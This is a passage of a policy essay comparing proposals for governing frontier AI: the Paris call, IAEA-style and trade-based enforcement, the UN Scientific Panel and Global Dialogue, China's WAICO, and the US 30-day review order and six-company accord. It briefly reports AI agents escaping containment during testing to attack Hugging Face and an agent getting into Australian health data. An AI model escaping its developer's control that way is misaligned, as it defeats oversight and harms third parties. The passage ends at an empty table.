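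The first request, for mandatory tests, is weaker than it looks because the signatories address it to companies and set no date. Tests are mandatory only if someone can compel companies to carry them out, which the signatories could do through their own laws. The wording about the institution is also cautious, since a UN member could "explore" the idea for years. Even so, the leaders named functions that no summit text had given to an international body. Ministers meeting in Seoul in 2024 had planned to define thresholds for severe risk. Under the Call, crossing one would at least lead to a meeting of states, although the leaders did not specify what the meeting could decide.

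Testing before release would also have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped during testing. A rule meant to prevent similar incidents would have to cover how companies contain their models in the laboratory.

Aguirre replied to the leaders three days after the launch. He welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted every country to adopt four measures immediately. Companies would need licences before developing a system and before releasing it, and would have to guarantee that it was safe and controllable. They would be liable for harm, and their executives could face criminal charges if it was significant. Governments would halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable successors. Companies that could not meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the market.

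Aguirre's list is much clearer than the Call about who must do what and what happens if they don't. It also depends less on diplomacy, because a country can license companies and close its market without waiting for the UN. But small countries have little leverage. A frontier developer might give up a small market rather than change how it trains its models, and the country would lose the product.

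Current methods for controlling and monitoring frontier models are imperfect, so an honest developer might be unable to give the proposed guarantee. The licence would then work as a ban on new frontier models until those methods improved. Some supporters would welcome a ban, but it is a much larger step than mandatory testing.

### What the Paris call requires

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a joint declaration by governments and companies. About 50 people joined by video. The lists of signatories vary because the organisers kept updating them. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published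 the next day, lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list.

Five of these nine governments had also signed the Call for Control in September. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

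The strength of the wording varies from one subject to another.

| Who | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | "Commit" | Disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate"; have ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use |
| Developers | "Acknowledge" | The risk that people will remove or get around a model's safeguards |
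| Developers | "Recognize the importance" | Internal risk management, monitoring and protection for their own researchers |
| Governments | "Commit" | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels |
| Governments | "Recognize the need" | Laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| All | "Agree" | Publish non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format |
| All | "Commit to ensure" | Strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |

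The Paris call creates no legal duty for anyone. "Strict compliance" requires nothing of a company in a country without such standards. The promise to support outside evaluation applies "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that gives evaluators little access today could argue that it already does enough. The shutdown promise is more specific and covers models that a company is still training or uses only internally, which is where the July incident began. But the signatories set no deadline for the work and named nobody to inspect it.

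CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the text has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as matters that need immediate results. Supporters of binding rules can point to one small gain in the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which add "verification" to that list.

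The Paris text is weaker on institutions than the Call for Control. Those who signed the Call in September wanted UN members to consider a body that could set standards and enable verification. In Paris, governments and companies agreed only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about serious incidents. The companies' presence may have softened the text, though some of the governments that joined in November had declined to sign the Call. Neither document mentions market power.

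### Three ways to enforce a limit

People who want an international body to enforce rules on AI often start from the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare its nuclear material and let the agency inspect it. Inspectors count the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the state's records. The IAEA does not impose sanctions itself, but if it concludes that a state has broken its obligations, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose them.

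An AI agency on this model would ask states to declare their largest data centres and training runs, and send inspectors to check. It would need a reliable technical way to tell what a data centre was doing. It would also share a political weakness with the IAEA, because the United States and China could each veto Security Council action against themselves.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, instead propose enforcing rules through trade. Their International AI Organization would certify states, not companies. It would set minimum standards, which each state would write into its own law, and each state would supervise its own developers. The organisation would then assess whether that supervision was good enough. States could refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export specialised chips to them. Trager and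 colleagues add that the organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification. Countries would then have to impose them on uncertified countries to keep their own certificates, which would give the uncertified countries another reason to join.

Civil aviation already works partly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well states oversee their airlines. The US aviation regulator separately assesses whether foreign authorities meet those standards. If a country's authority fails, its airlines cannot open new routes to the United States, which gives them a commercial reason to press their government for better supervision.

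Denying a state market access works as a penalty only if the loss hurts that state. A state whose airlines depend on flights to the United States has good reason to fix its aviation regulator. With frontier AI, the countries imposing the penalty often depend on the state they would exclude. If the United States stayed outside the system, certified countries would have to refuse American models and services that their own businesses use every day, and they might suffer most of the harm. The proposal is therefore much stronger if at least one of the two leading AI powers joins early.

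Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, focus on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. They argue that rules can constrain this process in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. A hypothetical rule might require a laboratory to stop and obtain an outside review before giving a new model internet access. The laboratory would report that it had stopped, and an auditor would examine its records and test their accuracy. Such a rule could have applied before the July attack, when there was no product to certify and counting chips would have revealed little about how well OpenAI contained its agents. But auditors would need regular access to the companies' most valuable secrets.

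The models can be combined. States could, for instance, certify one another's regulators and let international inspectors visit only the largest data centres. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered three other options: non-proliferation, in which states try to keep the technology from spreading; a verification-based regime, in which they check one another's compliance with agreed limits; and an "International Monopoly", in which a single international body controls the technology. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible, but that some policies would be worthwhile under all three. If they are right, governments can start on those policies before they settle the design of an institution.

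### Whether AI is too different from nuclear material

Critics of the IAEA comparison point out that uranium is easier to monitor than AI because it emits radiation and takes large, specialised plants to enrich. If inspectors find all of a state's declared uranium in place, they know that nobody has moved it elsewhere. But a trained AI model is a file, so finding it on its original server doesn't show how many copies exist. The chips that train a dangerous model can also run hospital software or a film studio's visual effects, so their presence is little evidence that a state is training one.

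Supporters reply that training a frontier model still takes very large numbers of advanced chips, housed in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors can find and count the chips and the data centres. This argument is fairly convincing for training but less so for running a model afterwards, which may take far less equipment. The developers who signed the Paris call acknowledged part of this problem when they mentioned people who strip the safeguards from models. Inspecting data centres might slow the creation of new dangerous models without doing much about existing ones.

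The IAEA's record is also mixed. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. Still, nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. Inspections probably deserve some of the credit, but military alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged states from building nuclear weapons.

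A deeper weakness of the comparison is that the IAEA's fullest inspections apply to states that gave up nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept much less. An AI agency would instead have to apply its strictest checks to the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. If it exempted them, it would leave out the main source of the risk and confirm Pakistan's fear that pacing would become gatekeeping. Aviation is a better precedent here, because the same safety standards apply to powerful and weak countries.

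### Whether a world regulator could abuse its power

A body that could halt training runs and inspect every laboratory would itself be dangerous in the wrong hands. A powerful government might use it to hold back foreign competitors or steal their secrets. Large companies could supply most of its experts and shape its standards to suit themselves. Its officials might gradually extend their authority from catastrophic risks to political speech. Citizens could not vote them out, and companies could not escape their authority by moving to another country.

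One answer is to give the body few powers. The institution proposed in the Call for Control would set standards, help with verification and convene states, but governments would still decide what to do. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would not license any company. These limits make abuse less likely, but they also make the body less able to restrain a determined government. The objection is most serious for an international monopoly, because one organisation would control the technology as well as the rules.

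Supporters can also reply that a few companies and two governments already hold much of this power, with little outside supervision. That is a good reason to want a check on them, but a new international body might not provide one, since it might come to depend on the same companies and governments. Whether it worked as a check would depend largely on who appointed its leaders, who paid for it, what it had to publish and where a company or a country could appeal. The leaders who signed the Call didn't specify any of this.

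## The case for a universal UN process that puts access and capacity first

An international regulator's authority would depend in large part on which countries wrote its rules, and most developing countries had no part in the early texts on AI. Many of them want the main forum to be the United Nations, where every state has a seat. The UN Secretariat and China agree, although China is also building its own organisation. Supporters of a UN process see the dangers of AI more broadly than the leaders who signed the Call for Control. They think a lack of useful AI in hospitals, schools and businesses can harm a country, as can a model that escapes its developer's control.

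### Legitimacy and access

In February 2026 Uruguay's representative addressed the General Assembly on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. According to the UN's account of the meeting, she repeated the bloc's call for international frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance.

This argument is partly democratic, since people should have some say in rules that affect them. It is also practical, because rule-makers in a few rich countries may not know how a system fails elsewhere. Developers optimise their models for only a few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so a safety test in English may reveal little about the medical advice a chatbot gives in Hausa.

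An invented example shows why lack of access can count as a harm. Out of 1,000 people with tuberculosis, a good radiologist would find the disease in 950 from their chest scans, and software would find it in 850. A regulator in a country with plenty of radiologists might reject the software because 100 more patients would go undiagnosed. If a country with no radiologists copied that decision, 850 patients whom the software would have diagnosed would go undiagnosed.

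The software might also do much worse on patients unlike those whose scans its developer used, and a health ministry without its own testers might never find out. For this reason, supporters of the UN process usually ask for capacity as well as access. Access means being able to use a system, while capacity also covers the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to adapt, test and regulate it. A government needs much of the same expertise to make AI safe as it does to expand its use.

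Dependence on foreign suppliers is a further worry. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice for many countries between proprietary American systems and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce compelled Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, and the suspension lasted 18 days. Foreign customers lost the service, and their governments had no say in the decision. Open-weight models avoid that risk, but a country still needs computers and engineers to run them.

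Campaign groups have turned these complaints into specific demands. In a submission to the UN in May 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to adopt the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The phrase comes from climate law, where it means that all countries must act, but those that did most to cause the problem and can best afford to fix it must do more. For AI, it could mean that the leading countries pay for computing power and training in other countries.

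The principle would put China in an awkward position, because it aligns itself with developing countries at the UN but is also one of the two leading AI powers. Climate negotiators spent decades arguing over how much to ask of China, and AI negotiators could easily have the same argument.

### How the Panel and the Dialogue work

The General Assembly set up both UN bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restricts both to non-military AI and gives neither power over governments or companies.

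| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | Governments, companies, academics and civil society |
| Main output | One summary report a year, with optional briefs on particular themes | A summary of each session, written by its two co-chairs |
| Meetings | Up to two briefings a year for the General Assembly, besides the Panel's own meetings | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
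| Main limit | Reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | It is a platform for discussion |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations |
| Current term | Members serve until February 2029 | One more session, in May 2027 |

The Inquirer reports that more than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 40 people to the Assembly. The resolution allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows the nominees' wide political range, with experts from Iran and Israel, and from Russia and Poland.

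The Assembly would normally approve such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. 117 members voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members have no recorded position. The United States objected to the whole exercise as UN overreach. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

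Governments had already disagreed about how much influence they should have over the Panel. According to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the developing countries' bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. This complicates the legitimacy argument, because a scientific body that answers to all governments gains a democratic mandate but may lose the independence that makes its findings valuable.

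### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All UN members could attend, and the UN's event page records delegations from 163 countries, many more than took part in any of the earlier initiatives. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200.

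Guterres opened the session with four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (杨, 2026), published by China's official news agency, lists human rights instead of red lines. Both may be shortening the same point, but a red line forbids something, and a general appeal to human rights may not. Guterres also proposed a child safety pledge, guaranteed access for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate.

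Priorities already differed in the written submissions before Geneva, where only governments ranked capacity-building first and most other groups chose safety. Tanner and colleagues report that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

Some organisations from the Global South also wanted limits on AI, so the dispute is not simply between poor countries and rich ones. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called agreed definitions of red lines a "critical outcome" for the session. Governments and campaigners from the same region may have different priorities because a ministry has to fund computers and training, while a campaign group may worry more about how the ministry will use them. Although ranking priorities means choosing between capacity and safety, a government may be able to fund both at once, for example by training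 people to test AI.

In January the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned that the session must not become "two days of scripted national statements". The organisers held thematic discussions and a plenary with companies and civil society, but on the second afternoon ministers were still giving national speeches left over from the first day.

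The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI offers a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
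3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a platform with universal membership.

The first two areas closely match the governments' ranking. None of the four deals mainly with the safety of frontier models, although "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the session's four themes and most non-government groups had put safety first. The four areas also don't include any red lines, sums of money, deadlines or references to market power. The co-chairs had to keep every government's support, which probably explains some of these omissions. They acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

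Even the agreement on human rights looks thin. EJIL: Talk! points out that the statement of the Group of 77 and China doesn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither do the statements of Türkiye and Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, so at least one member of the bloc wanted more on rights than its common text contained. A government that doesn't mention human rights doesn't necessarily oppose them. EJIL: Talk! concludes that universal access to AI, along with the ability to govern it, is the recurring theme most likely to produce commitments.

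### The Panel's first report and its critics

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the session. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The main warning in the UN (2026) press release is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Panel also found that governance is fragmented, largely voluntary and concentrated in the companies. It linked chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health harms. It concluded that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it.

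The Panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, agents that could handle two-hour tasks when one annual report appeared could handle tasks of 6.5 to 16 hours by the next. This pace shows why the Assembly asked for yearly reports. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years over each assessment, which is far too slow for AI. But a long cycle gives outside experts time to review several drafts, as CFR notes, and an annual one leaves less time for such review.

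Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the Panel's work. Governments can therefore learn from the report that safeguards are falling behind, but not which remedy the 40 experts would choose. The omission follows from the mandate and probably makes the findings easier for rival governments to accept.

The Panel's independence came under criticism within a week. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, noted that the report names its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. It also contains no declarations of interest from individual members. The critics found it awkward that a Panel warning about concentrated power was funded by three rich governments and a private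 fund rooted in technology wealth, but they said that none of this was evidence of capture.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel relies heavily on evidence from developers, or from groups close to them, for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. They add that the report presents a broad consensus, noting only that no member endorses every point, although the Panel's task includes recording scientific disagreement. They suspect that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the research interests of prominent members. Many developing countries would recognise that complaint, since the report gives much less space to the harms of AI already in use.

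The Panel's rules meet some of these objections. Under the resolution, candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. But the resolution doesn't require the Panel to publish them. On the day of the appointments, Britain's representative urged the members to agree how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to make those procedures public. Doing so would be an easy way to answer much of the criticism before the first comprehensive report in 2027.

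Other critics think the Panel was too timid about the industry. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, wants it to name the ownership and business model of big tech as its central finding. The Panel could document ownership, but judging the business model would be hard to reconcile with a mandate that forbids prescriptions.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has made its own case for access. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. President Xi Jinping said that AI should not be one country's "solo performance" but a "symphony of global collaboration", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

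Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva session opened. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the signatories. Guterres attended the ceremony, which gave the project some UN approval.

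Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The total was 38 by 9 November, according to a Xinhua report by 曹 and 孙 (*外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). China was the first to ratify, through a decision by the National People's Congress Standing Committee on 6 November (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026).

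The agreement creates an organisation more clearly than it creates obligations. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), describes an independent intergovernmental body that aims to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote cooperation and governance, and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds the aim of widening access to AI technologies and services. The ministry's account mentions no safety standard that members must meet, no inspection of their developers and no amount that China will spend. When China ratified, its foreign ministry was still talking about starting the organisation's operations.

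Experts at a closed discussion in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, were sceptical of WAICO. Some said it offered optics more than clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members. They also saw few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with AsiaOne's report that ten of the 29 signatories were African. One suggestion was that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. If so, countries can get much of the benefit without joining an organisation.

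Membership doesn't seem to require choosing sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, in June, signed the WAICO agreement in July and supported the Call for Control in September. A government that wants chips, models and training has good reason to take part in all three.

### Counting projects and counting money

The case for putting capacity first depends on someone paying to build that capacity. In Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly provided no new money, even for the two bodies it created. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary donations, including travel support for people from developing countries.

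UN agencies already do a good deal of work on AI. At the Geneva session, officials presented a survey of 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, reaching more than 190 countries and territories, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 initiatives, or 14%, involved more than one entity, so there is probably some duplication. AI tools appeared 508 times in the survey and research products 498. Training and reports on outcomes, the categories that come closest to showing whether anyone gained a skill, appeared 152 times.

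These figures count activities rather than money, so an initiative that trained a thousand civil servants would count the same as one that published a single paper. The survey therefore cannot show whether donors have delivered the money they promised, or how much of it reached the countries with the least computing power. A more useful account would list each pledge, the amount paid, who received it and what new abilities they had afterwards. Without one, donors can claim credit for capacity-building promises that nobody checks, a weakness the safety declarations share.

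Companies could fill some of the gap. The AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in Geneva on 8 July, brings heads of state from countries such as Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Large companies can provide connections and cloud services faster than most governments. But a ministry that builds its services on one company's cloud may find it expensive to switch providers, and may hesitate to regulate that company strictly.

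Some countries are pooling their efforts instead. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African "AI factory" initiative develops models in African languages and charges for services in local currencies. Chatham House recommends more of these "compute coalitions", in which countries share computing power and expertise so that they depend less on the United States and China.

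### The lowest common denominator

The main objection to a universal process is that its members can agree only on what the least willing of them will accept. Suppose that 100 governments want companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, 80 prefer voluntary reports and 13 want no reporting. A text that needs the support of all 193 might only encourage countries to exchange information. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) supports the process but acknowledges that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it harder for governments to agree on anything substantial.

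The General Assembly can, however, act without unanimity. It appointed the Panel by 117 votes to two, over American opposition, and a similar majority could adopt a demanding resolution on incident reports. The resolution would still be a recommendation and would do little to restrain frontier developers if their home countries ignored it.

Chatham House makes a more modest case for the UN process. Governments and organisations in Geneva discussed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which small groups of countries work on particular problems and the UN connects their efforts. Costa Rica suggested that national systems be minimally compatible by 2027. Governments would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing AI in several languages. A Kenyan company could then test a medical chatbot once and use the results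 with regulators in Brazil and Europe. This would help small companies most, because large ones can more easily afford to repeat the tests in every market.

That work is useful and fairly uncontroversial. Later binding rules would need some of it, because an inspector cannot compare incident reports from two countries that define "incident" differently. But as Chatham House says, the process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

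### What New York is meant to produce

The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors, who only had to organise a discussion and summarise it. Under the resolution, the new co-chairs must hold consultations between governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the date of that review as September 2027.

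A common understanding on priorities would be weaker than a treaty and might only be a list of topics, but it would be the first such list negotiated under a mandate from all UN members. The co-chairs must take other groups' contributions into account, but only governments will negotiate. Governments ranked capacity-building first in the written submissions, so they will probably put it above safety in the list unless the incidents of July to September 2026 have changed their minds.

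Participants in a Geneva workshop run by the Global Network Initiative and its partners complained that UN forums rarely explain how outside contributions affect the result. The co-chairs could address this complaint fairly easily by publishing the main proposals they receive and saying which ones they used.

At the September review, the General Assembly can also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. A new Secretary-General will be in office by then. The Secretary-General could give the Dialogue a lower priority but cannot abolish it alone, because the Assembly created it.

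## The case against global rules, and the voluntary agreements offered instead

The United States government does not want an international regulator for AI, or a UN process that might grow into one. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to bring AI under central control, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* describes this as a change of tone for the United States.

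The administration has taken the same position abroad. Kratsios repeated it in New Delhi in February 2026, and the American representative warned the Security Council against global governance again that September. At talks in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews reported in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

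The US administration's position has moved further at home. In his 2025 speech Kratsios dismissed existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. By the autumn of 2026 the administration had set up a voluntary review of frontier models, created a task force on AI and signed a safety accord with six companies. It now accepts that some severe risks need attention, but it wants American agencies and companies to deal with them.

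### Why the administration wants rules to stay national

Kratsios explained his reasoning in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He did support rules for particular uses and sectors, and he said that policies to safeguard the public interest were necessary to earn people's trust.

His main worry was that "bureaucracies and centralized control" would keep useful technology from people. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he said could have been a foundation for abundance but went unrealised for decades. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because national regulators license nuclear plants, and high building costs and local opposition also held the industry back. The IAEA, the international body in the field, promotes nuclear power as well as inspecting for weapons. The history of nuclear power may be a reason to avoid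 overly strict regulation, but a national regulator could be too strict as easily as an international one.

Kratsios also argued that AI governance "must be local", because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that centralisation in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. Voters cannot remove UN officials, but the United States would join a treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate approved, so this objection applies mostly to decisions an international body's staff might make later. The present arrangement has a similar problem. By Kratsios's figures, more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States, and few of them can vote for the government that supervises those companies.

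The administration is also trying to stay ahead of its rivals. Kratsios described its AI Action Plan as a strategy for "winning the AI race", and a rule that slows the leader may help everyone behind it. Suppose that American developers are 12 months ahead, and a treaty requires a three-month review of each new model before work on the next one can begin. The lead would disappear after four models if a rival ignored the treaty, but would stay at 12 months if the rival complied. This argument against global rules therefore depends on whether the United States could detect cheating.

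Finally, the administration thinks that existing law, with some updates, can handle most harms. A medical regulator would deal with medical AI, for instance, and a bank regulator with AI in banking. An executive order Trump signed in June 2026 takes the same approach to crime, directing the Attorney General to prioritise using existing criminal law against people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

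Existing law works well enough against a criminal who uses an AI agent to rob a bank, but it fits the July attack on Hugging Face badly. Prosecutors generally have to show that a person intended the intrusion, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for damages, but only after the harm had been done.

Kratsios also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Many developing countries would agree that it shuts them out, since they also put access first. But in the same speech he noted with pride that the biggest American AI and chip companies are each worth more than the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies. He said the United States did not want to lock customers in to one supplier, but he proposed no rule to prevent lock-in.

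The view has defenders outside government. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a commentary from an American think tank, praised Kratsios for using the 2025 speech to tell the UN, in a "respectful but firm tone", that it would not dictate American policy. It also took him to mean that the United States would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". A country that expects to lead forever has little reason to accept limits, but that expectation gives other countries little reassurance.

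Someone who distrusts the Trump administration could still prefer national rules, because nobody yet knows which safety rules work best. If countries try different ones, they can learn from each other's mistakes, whereas a mistake in a single global rule would affect every country. This argument is good for most uses of AI but weaker for frontier models, because countries also bear the consequences of other countries' experiments, as Australia found when an OpenAI agent got into its health data.

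### Thirty days with a new model

The June order is the administration's main attempt to examine frontier models before the public can use them. Trump signed it on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony over concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The official White House text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

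The process has three steps:

1. Federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, develop a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking and other cyber tasks.
2. A model that reaches a threshold on those tests becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any wider release.

An earlier draft of the executive order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Taking part is voluntary, and a developer needs no licence or clearance to release a model. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the order as a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

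Suppose officials discover on day 20 that a new model can break into the control systems of power stations. The order does not let them block the release, but they could warn the developer and the power companies, which would have ten days to fix the weakness. This would help, but only if the developer had chosen to take part.

The review also has gaps. Because the threshold depends on cyber skills, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might not qualify for review. And like the tests proposed in the Call for Control, a review just before release comes too late to prevent accidents during development.

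The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, but outsiders could not read it. On 9 September a coalition of campaign groups asked Trump to publish it and objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. The reason for keeping the rules for taking part secret is less clear. Tom's Hardware notes that the government also has a say in which firms get early access. A security company that could study a new model a month before its competitors would have a commercial advantage, and without published rules its competitors could not tell whether the choice was fair.

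### What the six companies promised

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Most sent their chief executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, while OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document is two pages long, one of them for signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

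Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it owns. The table combines the September promises with the December dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

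| Promise | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
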